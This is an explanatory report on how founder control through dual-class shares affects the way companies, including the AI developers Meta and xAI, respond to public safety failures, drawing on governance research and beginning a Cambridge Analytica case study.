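# Founder control and how AI companies respond to public safety failures

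## What founder control is and how outside pressure reaches a founder

A founder controls a company when they hold enough votes to decide shareholder ballots alone, including the election of directors. Founder control is common among large technology companies, including two of the leading AI developers, Meta and xAI. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, has been part of the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. When a founder-controlled company's product harms people, outside shareholders cannot replace the person in charge. Scholars disagree about whether this makes a company slower or quicker to correct itself.

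### Shares, votes and the power to dismiss

A share carries a claim on a company's profits and, usually, a vote. Shareholders use their votes mainly to elect the board of directors, which hires the chief executive, sets their pay and can fire them. An outsider who wants to remove a chief executive must therefore persuade the board, or persuade enough shareholders to elect a different board. In a company with a single class of shares, votes are proportional to ownership, so a tenth of the equity carries a tenth of the votes.

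A shareholder with more than half the votes wins every ordinary ballot. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, call this a "lock on control" and treat a guaranteed right to elect most of the board as equivalent. A shareholder can also have control with less than half the votes. On the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance, one speaker put the threshold for effective control at around 30% of the shares in a company with a single class of stock.

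De facto control is looser still, meaning the power to decide what a company does without a majority of its votes, for instance through reputation or a loyal board. In 2014 a court in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, held that a shareholder with 17% could count as a controller. In 2025 Delaware's legislature set a fixed test that requires a third of the votes or a contractual right to appoint most of the board. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025), that test leaves out many founders who run their companies with influence far beyond their votes.

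### How a tenth of the equity becomes a majority

Most founders of large companies have sold so much stock that they own less than half of it. They keep control through dual-class shares, in which one class carries more votes per share than the other, often ten to one.

Bebchuk and Kastiel give the example of a company with 1,000 shares. The founder owns 91 shares with ten votes each, and the public owns 909 shares with one vote each, so the founder has 910 votes to the public's 909. More generally, suppose the founder owns a fraction *x* of the equity, all in shares with *k* votes each, and everyone else holds one-vote shares. The founder has a majority when *kx* > 1 − *x*, or *x* > 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes a share, the founder needs just over 1/11 of the equity, or about 9.1%. With twenty, the ratio Lyft and Pinterest chose for their 2019 listings, the founder needs about 4.8%. If the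 public's shares carry no votes, the founder can keep a majority with any stake, however small.

A founder usually needs somewhat more than the formula gives, because other early holders own some of the high-vote stock. At Facebook (now Meta), Zuckerberg needed at least 12.8% of the equity to keep control in 2016. Some companies write control into their charters instead of relying on voting ratios. The Ford family has 40% of the votes at Ford Motor Company however little stock it owns, and in early 2015 it owned 1.78%. Bebchuk and Kastiel examined 122 controlled dual-class companies from a broad index of American shares in 2017. More than 80% had rules that would let the controller stay in charge with less than 10% of the equity.

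The wedge is the gap between a holder's share of the votes and share of the equity. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reported that Musk would have about 82% of the votes after the company's listing. Its share counts put his equity at about 46%, or 40% without stock that he can already vote but has yet to earn. His wedge is wide, but his equity stake is far larger than the small minority stakes that most worry Bebchuk and Kastiel.

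Stock exchanges classify a listed company as a "controlled company" if one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Nasdaq doesn't require these companies to have a majority of directors independent of management, or independent committees on pay and board nominations, but it does require an independent audit committee. A controlled company can still choose to have an independent board, although its controller can vote the directors out.

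### How a scandal reaches the person in charge

At an ordinary company, the board is the nearest source of pressure. Directors who fear for the firm's reputation, or their own, can order a change of course or hire a new chief executive. Founder control largely removes this pressure, because the founder can replace any director who tries. At SpaceX, only the holders of the high-vote shares can remove Musk, and he owns most of those shares. Fund overseers concluded in a letter reported by Fortune (2026) that he can lose his post only by voting against himself.

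A founder with voting control can withstand both shareholder votes and hostile takeovers. Outside investors can propose resolutions and withhold support from directors, and a large protest vote may embarrass the founder, but it cannot force the founder to act. A hostile bidder cannot buy up cheap shares after a scandal and install new managers. Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, observed that such controllers face neither contested elections nor hostile takeovers.

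A hired chief executive owns little of the company and so loses little when its value falls, but can be fired. A founder who owns most of the equity has a secure job but bears most of any loss in value. A founder with a majority of the votes and a small part of the equity is disciplined by neither the risk of being fired nor the risk of bearing most of the loss. Bebchuk and Kastiel's case against this structure centres on that combination.

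A falling share price still puts some pressure on a founder who controls the company. It reduces the founder's own wealth in proportion to their stake, makes stock less useful for paying staff, and raises the cost of selling new shares. But it no longer leads to the takeover bid or boardroom revolt that would threaten a hired manager's job.

Lenders can act without votes. They protect themselves with covenants (conditions written into a loan) and with a claim on the company's assets that ranks ahead of the shareholders'. Bebchuk and colleagues contrast this with the weak position of outside shareholders in a controlled firm. Investors can also refuse to buy new stock. A refusal to lend or invest has more force when the company badly needs money. A firm that funds its expansion from profits can ignore a reluctant lender, but SpaceX warned in its filing that its AI business will require heavy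 capital spending.

A founder-controlled company can still lose customers and advertisers, and regulators can still fine it, block a product or order a recall. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that makes large platforms assess and reduce the risks of their services, allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. But the founder decides how much these losses matter and how to respond, because the board has no independent power to overrule those decisions.

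Shareholders can also sue. In a derivative suit, they act on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors or controller. Other shareholder suits challenge a particular decision, and these have made founders with secure voting majorities change course. In 2016 Facebook adopted a plan to issue non-voting stock, which would have let Zuckerberg keep control with about 4% of the equity. The company abandoned the plan in September 2017 while facing a shareholder suit over it.

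This route has since narrowed. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026), in *Controllers Unbound*, argue that Delaware's 2025 law will hand controllers large private gains at a still larger cost to public investors. In a post for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026), they describe the constraints on controllers in Texas and Nevada as weak too. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and its bylaws send certain shareholder claims to mandatory arbitration. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2025), in *Control and Its Discontents*, argue instead that the courts had become too strict with controllers. They see little economic reason for strict judicial scrutiny except in buyouts of the minority and similar deals, and they would have Delaware defer more to market forces.

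A lever is an outside pressure that can change a company's conduct, such as a fine, a block, a recall, a lawsuit or a refusal of capital. Founder control removes the levers that depend on winning a vote and leaves those that cost the company money or affect the founder personally.

### Shield or freedom to act

The case against founder control rests on private benefits, which are gains that a controlling founder gets from a decision and does not share with other shareholders. The plainest example is a contract that steers company money to the founder's other business. Bebchuk and Kastiel also count less tangible gains, such as staying on as chief executive, building a legacy, or moving the world in a direction the founder favours. After a safety failure, the private benefit might be avoiding backing down in public or keeping a feature the founder likes.

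A founder with a small stake gets all of the personal benefit from a decision but bears only a fraction of the harm to the company. Suppose a decision is worth $100 million to the founder personally and harms the company. With 25% of the equity, the founder has reason to hold back only if the harm to the company exceeds $400 million. With 5%, the harm must exceed $2 billion. The distortion grows faster as the stake shrinks, so a drop from 10% to 5% makes far more harmful decisions attractive to the founder than a drop from 30% to 25%.

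*The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI* (2026), by the investor-advocacy group Open MIC, argues that social media companies shielded their founders from investors, that this allowed unchecked decisions which contributed to real-world harm, and that AI raises the stakes. The paper is written to advance a campaign. The link it draws from share structure to harm is plausible, but establishing it would require cases in which companies with other share structures faced similar failures.

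*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (Goshen and Hamdani, 2016) argues that founders want control because they believe in a plan that investors cannot properly judge. Goshen and Hamdani doubt that most controllers want power in order to exploit other shareholders. When results are poor, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the manager is incompetent or unlucky, or whether the plan needs more time. Investors will therefore want the right to end the plan, while the founder will want the right to continue it.

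Goshen and Hamdani's main example is Henry Ford, who started three car companies. Investors controlled the first two. They shut down the first after Ford insisted on perfecting the design before selling anything, and they replaced him at the second. He kept control of the third, the Ford Motor Company, and it succeeded. Goshen and Hamdani add that the second company, renamed Cadillac, also did well. They use the story to show why a founder values control and do not offer it as proof that founders are right.

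Their argument does not cover safety, but it is easy to extend to it. A founder may believe that a risky feature will lose the company the public's trust in five years. With secure control, that founder can withdraw the feature today and accept a bad quarter without fearing a takeover. The founder does not have to persuade a board, so the change can come within hours. A hired chief executive who made the same choice would have to justify the lost revenue to investors, who cannot observe an accident that was avoided.

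The extension has two weaknesses. First, Goshen and Hamdani's central case is an owner who holds most of the votes and most of the equity, and so bears most of the losses from mistakes, while a dual-class founder may bear only a small share. Second, secure control lets founders act on whatever they believe, so a founder whose vision includes the risky feature can keep it against all advice. Bebchuk and Kastiel add that even a gifted controller will make more costly choices as their equity stake falls. Samuel Lee and a co-author surveyed theoretical work on voting rights and concluded that it remains open whether a one-share, one-vote rule would improve how companies are run.

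Both accounts concern losses to shareholders. They include harm to users only when it leads to a fine, a lawsuit or lost business for the company. If a harmful product is profitable, outside shareholders may want to keep it as much as the founder does, in which case their lack of power does not make the public less safe. Founder control can slow a safety response only where shareholders or an independent board would have pushed for a faster one.

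### A simple model of the founder's choice

The logic of Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis, in which a controller compares a share of the company's loss with the whole of a private gain, carries over to the decision to fix a safety problem. A founder who owns a fraction *a* of the equity will make the fix when

*a*(*pF* + *D*) + *L* > *aC* + *B*

The left side is what the founder loses by refusing. *F* is the size of a possible fine and *p* is its probability, *D* is lost business, and *L* is personal liability, which falls on the founder alone. The right side is what the founder gives up by agreeing: a share of the cost of the fix, *C*, and the whole of *B*, the private benefit of not yielding. Dividing by *a* shows how large the company's expected loss must be before the founder acts:

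*pF* + *D* > *C* + (*B* − *L*)/*a*

Suppose, for illustration, that *C* = $100 million, *B* = $20 million and *L* = 0. The company would gain from a fix once its expected losses passed $100 million. A founder with 40% of the equity, close to Musk's stake in SpaceX without his unearned stock, would wait until they passed $150 million. A founder with 13%, close to Zuckerberg's floor at Facebook in 2016, would wait until they passed about $254 million. If a $1 billion fine were the only possible loss, a regulator would need to raise its probability to about 15% to persuade the first founder to make the fix and about 25% to persuade the second.

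Other shareholders share the cost of a fine on the company, but the founder bears personal liability alone. Each extra million of *L* lowers the threshold by 2.5 million for the founder with 40%, and by 7.7 million for the founder with 13%. Once *L* equals *B*, the threshold drops to 100 for both. If the model is roughly right, pressure on founders personally should most affect those with the smallest stakes.

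The same arithmetic shows why the threat of dismissal matters so much at ordinary companies. A hired chief executive with 0.1% of the equity and the same private benefit would hold out until expected losses passed 20,100 if nothing else were at risk. The prospect of losing the job, which is zero for a founder with control, adds a term to the left side of the inequality beside *L*. If that term is worth 20 to the chief executive, the threshold falls to 100.

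*B* is negative for a founder who would be personally ashamed of the harm or who cares about safety for its own sake. With *B* = −20, the founder with a 40% stake acts once expected losses pass 50, and the founder with 13% pays for the fix even if the company expects to lose nothing by refusing. A smaller stake gives the founder's own wishes more weight in the decision, whether they favor the fix or oppose it, so the model is consistent with both theories. Which theory fits a company depends on what its founder wants and on what the founder believes about *p* and *D*, since a founder who expects no fine will behave like one who does not mind paying it.

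### The response record

Expected fines and private motives are hard to observe, but conduct after a failure leaves traces. A response record sets out five points for each case:

1. Time to first action: how long the company took, after the failure became public, to change the product, its rules or its staff. A statement of concern is not an action.
2. Whether the company fixed the cause. Deleting harmful output deals with a symptom, while changing the system or the policy that produced it deals with the cause.
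3. Whether the fix held, or the same failure came back, or the company undid the change when attention moved elsewhere.
4. What the company admitted, on a range from denial to a full account of what went wrong.
5. Who or what changed, such as a departure at the top, a new seat on the board or a lasting procedure.

The two theories predict different responses to public safety failures. If control gives a founder useful freedom, founder-controlled firms should act early and fix the causes, even when this visibly reduces revenue. If control instead shields the founder from outside pressure, relapses should be common and leadership changes rare. The first action may still come fast in that case, because one person can order it, so speed alone does little to show which theory is right.

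### Who controls the leading AI companies

Ownership differs widely among the companies that build the most capable AI models. Google and Meta have dual-class shares, and *How to Control Controller Conflicts* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) notes that controllers of such companies often own only a small part of the equity. Google is a borderline case of founder control because two founders of its parent company, Alphabet, together hold a majority of votes. At OpenAI and Anthropic, bodies with a public purpose choose, or will choose, most of the directors.

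xAI moved in the other direction, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The company became a benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose in its charter) in April 2023 and gave up that status in May 2024. The institute describes DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, only as a for-profit company, which doesn't show who controls it.

| AI company | Who controls it | Founder control? |
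|---|---|---|
| xAI | Elon Musk, with about 82% of the votes in its parent, SpaceX, after the 2026 listing | Yes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with a majority of votes through high-vote shares | Yes |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through high-vote shares in Alphabet | Only jointly |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | No |
| Anthropic | A board on which the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake, selects a growing share of directors, eventually a majority | No |
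| DeepSeek | A private for-profit company; voting control unconfirmed | Unclear |

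## What studies of dual-class and family-controlled firms have found

No published study appears to compare how quickly founder-controlled firms and other firms correct a product that has harmed the public. Economists have mostly studied how the people in control of a firm use shareholders' money, because accounts and share prices record it. A smaller body of work on how firms behave after accounting irregularities, antitrust charges and data breaches is more relevant to safety failures, but most of it classifies firms by whether a founder or family is involved rather than by who holds the votes.

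### Spending shareholders' money

Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, tested whether controllers whose share of the votes far exceeds their share of the equity use company money to benefit themselves. They studied 503 American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2003. Officers and directors together held on average 66.8% of the votes and 39.4% of the equity. Masulis and colleagues measured the gap by dividing the share of votes by the share of equity, which gave a median of about 1.7. Musk's 82% of the votes at SpaceX and 40 to 46% of the equity give a ratio of 1.8 to 2.1, close to the sample median. Zuckerberg's minimum in 2016, just over half the votes and 12.8% of the equity, gives a ratio of about 4.

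If investors expect a controller to waste money, an extra dollar of company cash should add less to the value of the public's shares. Masulis and colleagues tested this by relating each company's yearly stock return, minus its industry's return, to the change in its cash. They let the effect of cash vary with the vote-to-equity ratio. An extra dollar was worth about 3.7 cents less for each additional point on the ratio. The middle half of the companies had ratios between 1.3 and 2.3, so the value of an extra dollar differed by about four cents across that range. The effect is small, and the estimate is significant only at the 10% level, the loosest of the usual thresholds.

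Companies with higher ratios also paid their chief executives more than comparable firms did, got less value from large capital projects, and made acquisitions that investors liked less. They were less likely to withdraw from a deal after the stock market reacted badly to it. The result on withdrawn deals is the closest to a safety response, because it concerns a controller who continues with a decision after learning that it was badly received. Adams and Ferreira (2026) note in their survey of the field, *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, that all four patterns were stronger where insiders held more than half of the votes. They regard the evidence as mostly correlational because companies choose their own share structures.

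Insiders can have a high ratio of votes to equity because they hold many votes or because they hold little equity. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, separated the two using a comprehensive list of American dual-class firms from 1995 to 2002. They measured firm value by Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. Firm value rose with insiders' share of the equity and fell with their share of the votes.

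Gompers and colleagues then tried to rule out other traits that might drive both ownership and value. They predicted each firm's ownership from its characteristics at listing, such as whether the company carried a person's name, and repeated the analysis with those predictions. The equity result mostly held, but the voting result mostly disappeared. Adams and Ferreira doubt the method because a founder's name on the company may itself affect its value. But they note that only the equity result held up under every approach in Gompers and colleagues' paper.

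Small stakes may therefore do more damage than extra votes, which fits both Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument and the model of the founder's choice.

Losses to shareholders do not imply harm to anyone else. *Excess insider control and corporate social responsibility* (Forst, Chavez and colleagues, 2021) found that dual-class firms with more excess control had weaker social responsibility scores, mainly on employees and communities. These scores combine many kinds of conduct and disclosure, so they are weak evidence about product safety.

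Forst and Hettler (2018), in *Disproportionate Insider Control and the Demand for Audit Quality*, studied 499 American dual-class firms between 2000 and 2016. Firms whose controllers had a larger excess of votes over equity were more likely to hire one of the four biggest audit firms or an industry specialist. They also paid higher audit fees and relied less on the auditor for other services. Forst and Hettler argue that controllers have reason to accept closer checks because investors pay less for shares in a company they cannot discipline, and controllers share that loss. Consistent with this, the discount was smaller at firms with better auditors.

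Dayani (2026), which Adams and Ferreira review, similarly finds that dual-class firms voluntarily issue more earnings forecasts than other firms, particularly when the news is bad. Both findings concern financial disclosure, which investors can reward directly. A controlling shareholder has less to gain from being candid about a danger to users if investors do not expect that danger to cost the company money.

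### Benefits that fade with age

The effect of dual-class shares seems to change over a company's life. *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2019, revised August 2026) covers American companies from 1971 to 2022. About 1,150 of them had dual-class shares at some point. Roughly 230 adopted the structure after starting with a single class, and roughly 350 merged their classes into one, a step known as unification.

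Kim and colleagues compared how companies changed after switching structure with how companies that kept theirs changed over the same period. This removes the effects of lasting differences between companies and of shocks that affected them all, provided the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the switch, as they did in the years before it.

Tobin's q rose by 0.21 in the year a company adopted dual-class shares. The gain held for about five years and had essentially disappeared after ten. Patents, which Kim and colleagues use as a sign of the founder's effort, rose and stayed higher. After a company combined its share classes into one, q fell at first and then recovered, while patents stayed lower.

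Their model traces this pattern to a promise that shareholders cannot make. A founder puts in effort at the start, and the effort raises the company's earnings for good. If each share has one vote, shareholders can dismiss the founder once the work is done. The founder foresees this and works less. Secure control removes the fear, but it also lets the founder divert a growing fraction of earnings:

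*b*(*t*) = φ(1 − e^(−τ*t*))

Here φ is the largest fraction the founder can ever divert, and τ is the speed at which the founder becomes entrenched. Let *x*₂ be the founder's effort with dual-class shares and *x*₁ the lower effort with a single class. If shareholders of the single-class company replace the founder with a manager who diverts nothing, the dual-class company pays the higher dividend only while

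1 − *b*(*t*) > *x*₁/*x*₂

If secure control raises effort by a quarter, so that *x*₁/*x*₂ is 0.8, the dual-class company loses its advantage once the founder diverts 20% of earnings.

Investors seem to expect dual-class shares to benefit young companies more than mature ones. When companies no more than 12 years old announced a switch to dual-class shares, their stock rose 2.9% more than expected from market movements. The reaction for older companies was 3.5 percentage points lower, or slightly negative. Mature dual-class companies also adjusted their investment less to changing opportunities when sales growth was low. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that founders protect what they have built. A founder who is reluctant to close a failing business may be just as reluctant to withdraw a harmful feature, but nobody has tested this.

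Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024) found a similar life cycle when they matched 563 dual-class listings with comparable single-class ones. Adams and Ferreira report that the dual-class companies in the study were worth more until the sixth year after listing and less from the seventh. The early premium appeared only at companies run by founders younger than 49. Meta listed in 2012, so it is well past the age at which the average advantage disappeared.

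### Families, founders and the right comparison

Many studies compare dual-class firms with single-class firms in general. Anderson and co-authors (2023) object that this mixes the effect of the shares with the effect of the owner. They studied companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American stocks, from 2001 to 2017. At 89% of the dual-class firms, a founding family held the high-vote shares, whereas most single-class firms were not family firms. The usual comparison therefore adds up two gaps:

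(dual-class family firms − single-class non-family firms) = (dual-class family firms − single-class family firms) + (single-class family firms − single-class non-family firms)

Share structure can explain only the gap between the two kinds of family firm. The rest reflects family control.

In one study, dual-class family firms earned outside shareholders about 2.5 percentage points a year more than single-class non-family firms. Single-class family firms also earned a premium. David Reeb, a co-author of the study, wrote in a 2026 article for ECGI, a European network of corporate governance researchers, that the difference between the two kinds of family firm is not statistically significant. He concluded that investors are pricing the family's involvement rather than the dual-class voting structure.

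According to Reeb, family firms earn higher returns because investors demand them for holding riskier shares, not because the firms are better managed. Their performance in bad times supports this explanation. When a shock hits their industry, family firms underperform by 280 to 440 basis points, depending on how the researchers measure the shock. Reeb adds that this does not rule out mispricing altogether. The finding also does not show how family firms respond to their own mistakes, because an industry shock affects many companies at once and need not involve misconduct. A family firm could lose more in a downturn and still be quick to recall a dangerous product.

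The objection applies equally to AI companies. Comparing Meta with OpenAI would mix the effect of Zuckerberg's votes with the effect of having a founder in charge, and with many other differences between the companies. It would be better to compare Meta with a company whose founder dominates it without a majority of the votes, because the founder's presence would then be roughly constant.

Results for families may not hold for founders. Ahrens, Kowalzick and colleagues (2025), in *Crisis Reveals Character*, found that founders and founding families use different turnaround strategies when a firm is in crisis, with different results. They attribute this to how the two groups see themselves, family owners as relatives and founders as independent entrepreneurs.

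Not all dual-class companies are controlled by a founder. Field and Lowry (2022), whose work Adams and Ferreira summarise, studied American listings from 1988 to 2017. Only about a third of the dual-class companies were founder firms. In about 22%, a corporate parent held the high-vote shares, and in nearly 60%, the chief executive controlled less than 10% of the votes. An average across all dual-class companies can therefore hide the effect of a founder with a secure majority.

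Adams and Ferreira found that companies with unequal voting rights grew from about 10% of American listings in 2000 to about 35% in 2025. The recent growth was concentrated in venture-backed, founder-led technology firms, which are similar to Meta. Older studies mostly covered family and media companies, so recent studies deserve more weight here where the two disagree.

### Who loses the job

Recent findings on dismissal conflict with those of older studies. If extra votes protect founders, chief executives of dual-class companies should stay longer, and at first sight they do. Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025), in *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms*, matched each of 79 venture-backed dual-class companies to two similar single-class companies. After listing, the median chief executive stayed 5.6 years at the dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the single-class ones.

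Takeovers account for the difference. Buyers acquired 32% of the single-class companies but 16% of the dual-class ones. Apart from takeovers, about 7.0% of chief executives left each year at dual-class companies and 7.6% at single-class companies. Poor performance explained an estimated 66% of departures at dual-class companies and 59% at single-class companies, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

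Adams and Ferreira reached the same conclusion in a study of 3,290 companies that listed between 2000 and 2025. Over the first ten years, a chief executive's expected time in the job was 6.24 years at a dual-class company and 6.53 at a single-class one. For founders, the difference was only seven weeks. Founders were expected to stay 1.12 years longer than other chief executives over the decade. An earlier study by Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter, of companies that listed in the 1990s, found that chief executives left dual-class firms slightly less often and that poor accounting results had less effect on turnover there.

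These findings weaken the claim that dual-class shares make a chief executive impossible to remove, but the shares may still offer some protection, since takeovers of dual-class companies are rare. A founder can also step down as chief executive and keep their voting power. Aran and colleagues found no link between turnover and the chief executive's own voting power, but their sample of 79 companies may be too small to reveal one.

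Aran and Pollman, in *Ousted*, argue that the debate over founder control has overlooked how many founders have been forced out. Still, founder status seems to offer some protection. Kowalewski, Majda-Kariozen and Socha (2019), in *Founder Involvement in CEO Turnover*, examined 484 changes of chief executive between 2000 and 2015 and found that founders with poor results were less likely to be fired than outsiders.

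Direct evidence on whether chief executives are dismissed after misconduct comes from companies with accounting irregularities. Leone and Liu (2010), in *Accounting Irregularities and Executive Turnover in Founder-Managed Firms*, studied 96 newly public companies that had disclosed such irregularities. After the disclosures, 29% of chief executives who were founders lost the position, compared with 49% of those who were not.

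Leone told the magazine CFO that founder-run companies dismissed their finance chief more than 80% of the time, compared with a usual rate of around 65%. When a founder stayed on as chief executive, about 60% of finance chiefs left, twice the rate under other chief executives who kept their jobs.

Leone and Liu found no evidence that founders kept their jobs because they knew less about accounting and so bore less of the blame. Accounting knowledge, measured by business degrees and accounting experience, explained none of the difference. Finance chiefs fired by founder-led companies were also less likely than others to face action from the American securities regulator and more likely to find new work, which suggests that some were scapegoats. Boards may also have kept founders because they were harder to replace, and the study did not separate founders with voting control from those without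 it. The study does show why a response record should note who left, since a company can dismiss a senior executive and leave the person with the most power in place.

Amore and Marzano (2022), in *Corporate Ownership and Antitrust Violations*, found that family firms in Italy were less likely than others to face antitrust indictments. To separate the effect of ownership from that of other traits, they used a change in the law that made it easier to pass control within a family. The effect was stronger for firms that were large relative to their home city, which they attribute to concern for reputation. A family that meets its neighbours and employees every day may have more to lose from a scandal than a founder with users around the world.

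ECGI's *Family firms rebuild from the inside not the outside* reports that after authorities impose a penalty, family firms change their financing and investment less than other firms do, but make significant changes in top management. These management changes do not necessarily reduce family control, since one relative can replace another. No study appears to have tested whether controlled firms repeat their violations more often than other firms.

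### How firms win back trust

Companies often repair their reputations without fixing what went wrong. In *Hacking Corporate Reputations*, Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2024) studied what companies do after data breaches. A breach can strike almost any firm unpredictably and usually reveals little about the quality of its products, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of a damaged reputation. To check whether the results held beyond breaches, they added 2,700 events in which a firm's reputational risk rose sharply, using data from RepRisk, a provider that tracks bad news about companies.

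Breaches and RepRisk events each cost shareholders about 1 to 1.5% of the company's stock market value, and valuations stayed lower for up to five years. Companies then spent more on building goodwill. In the four years after a breach, they gave $700,000 to $1.49 million more to charity each year than unaffected companies. After a RepRisk event, the increase was $980,000 to $1.85 million. Their political committees gave $100,000 to $250,000 more in the next election cycle. These sums are small compared with the losses, since a 1% loss for a company worth $10 billion is $100 million.

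Some spending did address the problem. Companies were 12 percentage points more likely to discuss computer security in their annual reports after a breach, which Akey and colleagues take as a sign of investment in security. Companies also raised wages by $600 to $1,200 per employee, but only when the breach had exposed employees' own records. Companies with large government contracts increased their political donations more than others, and donations rose more after regulatory violations than after social or product-related events.

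Firms seem to direct their repair efforts at whichever group can hurt them. If that holds for AI companies, users who cannot easily leave a service will get less attention than advertisers, staff or regulators. Akey and colleagues pool founder-controlled firms with all others in their main results, so those results show how firms in general attempt repairs but not whether founder-controlled firms do so differently.

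Firms also differ in how much publicity they attract, which complicates comparisons of their responses. Han, Pollock and Paruchuri followed press coverage of 224 data breaches at 157 American companies for two weeks after disclosure. According to a summary by the Strategic Management Society (2024), a firm with a strong reputation for quality attracted more coverage when the breach was severe. Breaches at "celebrity" firms, which the public follows with excitement, tended to draw coverage even when people did not see them as severe. A company with a famous founder may therefore act sooner than a lesser-known rival only because it faces more pressure.

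Press criticism can influence controllers even when other shareholders cannot outvote them. In *The Media and Firm Reputation Roles in Corporate Governance Improvements*, Lauterbach and Pajuste compared 72 companies in seven European countries that voluntarily gave up dual-class shares with 214 that kept them. They measured hostility to dual-class shares partly by counting articles in the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal Europe that used the phrase "one share one vote", and found 129 between 1994 and 2009, all critical of the structure.

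When such criticism grew, more companies gave up the structure. Companies about to sell new shares were also more likely to give it up, and over 40% of the companies that unified their shares later issued stock. But the yearly count of articles is the same for every company, so anything else that turned opinion against unequal votes in those years could have produced the same pattern. Lauterbach and Pajuste therefore also used a count of articles on corporate governance in general from four newspapers, three of them American, because European unifications are unlikely to have influenced that count.

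The sample also leaves out companies that later left the stock exchange. The result is still relevant to founder control because these controllers gave up votes that nobody could have taken from them. It suggests that bad publicity has the most effect when a company needs investors' money.

### The defence of dual-class shares

Lel, Netter and colleagues (2021), in *Dual-Class Shares and Firm Valuation*, tested the defenders' claim that secure control protects long-term projects. They examined 13 steps for or against a rule requiring one vote per share, which American regulators and stock exchanges moved towards in the 1980s. Because each step affected every company on an exchange, the test does not depend on which companies had chosen dual-class shares.

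Investors at first welcomed restrictions on dual-class shares. Stocks on the two exchanges that had previously allowed such shares rose by an average of 3.9% in response to steps that made a ban more likely. Investors in research-intensive companies were less enthusiastic. By 1990, companies on those two exchanges had fallen behind similar companies on the New York Stock Exchange, where the restrictions had changed less. The average company's research spending on the two exchanges fell by 12.5%, and profitability and market value also fell.

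Lel and colleagues conclude that dual-class shares help innovative companies that have some other check on managers, such as an independent chair or large institutional investors. That condition matters for AI because critics worry most about controllers who face few checks of any kind.

Critics often propose a sunset clause, which ends the extra votes after a set period or when the founder transfers the shares. Kim and colleagues found that merging the share classes reduced firm value, at least for a time, at companies without such a clause but had no clear effect at companies with one. They suggest that founders who know their control will end put less into the company from the start, so less is lost when it does. Alternatively, investors may have already accounted for the change because they knew about the clause.

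Shares with extra votes might make it easier to replace a founder. In a model by Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner, which Adams and Ferreira describe, a founder who must sell a large block of shares to hand over control will hold out for a better price, because the founder knows more than the buyer about what the shares are worth. If the founder's shares carry extra votes, fewer of them need to change hands, so a deal is easier to reach. The argument assumes the founder is willing to sell, so it gives little reason to expect a sale when the founder values control for its own sake.

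An analysis on the Shareholder Forum's website compared the 244 companies in the Russell 3000 that had more than one share class with the rest of the index. Over the ten years to October 2024, the companies with multiple share classes returned 8.19% a year, against 7.45% for the others. These figures are not adjusted for family control or differences in risk, the two main factors in Anderson and co-authors' objection.

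According to the same analysis, none of the most notorious corporate collapses happened at a dual-class company. It lists nine, including Enron, WorldCom and Lehman Brothers. One of the nine, Arthur Andersen, was a partnership with no public shareholders. Dual-class firms make up about 8% of the index. If the other eight collapses had occurred at random, the chance that none would be at a dual-class company is about one half, so the list is weak evidence that the structure prevents disasters. The analysis itself mentions Hollinger International, a dual-class company whose chief executive, Conrad Black, faced fraud charges for diverting its assets.

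### From listed firms to AI labs

Most of this research measures harm to investors, so it bears on safety only where a failure also costs the company money. Its central measure, the ratio of control to equity used by Masulis and colleagues, is also unsuitable for some AI labs. Members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust do not gain financially from the company's decisions, and their task is to serve a public purpose. But because they choose directors without owning any of the company, their ratio would be infinite, and the results, taken literally, would predict very poor conduct. The studies therefore provide little evidence about bodies of this kind, or about the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

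An AI company can change a chatbot's instructions within hours of a scandal and reverse the change a week later. Researchers usually work with yearly accounts, which would miss both changes.

Lauterbach and Pajuste's evidence on new share sales is probably the most applicable to AI developers, at least those that depend on outside capital. The effect should be weaker at Meta, which can pay for much of its AI work from advertising profits.

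A statistical test of whether founder control affects AI safety would need many failures of similar severity and publicity, at companies that differed mainly in who held the votes. Among the leading developers, only Meta and xAI clearly have a founder with a majority of the votes, so for now the evidence has to come from individual cases.

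## Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Mark Zuckerberg was Facebook's controlling shareholder, chief executive and chairman. Courts were still ruling on Facebook's conduct in late 2026.

### How the data left Facebook

In a complaint against Facebook, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2019) said that the company at first let outside developers collect data on the people who installed their apps and on many of those people's friends. It said that in 2014 an academic researcher who had built such an app agreed to gather data for Cambridge Analytica.

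A survey firm paid about 270,000 Facebook users to install the app and take a personality test. The app recorded their names, birthdates, locations and "likes", and the same details for many of their friends. The researcher found which likes went with which test results, then used the pattern to predict the personalities of friends who had not taken the test. Cambridge Analytica used these scores to target political advertisements. In 2015 it paid £200,000 for underlying data on about 30 million Americans, or roughly 110 for each person who took the test. The total may have reached 87 million people, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026).

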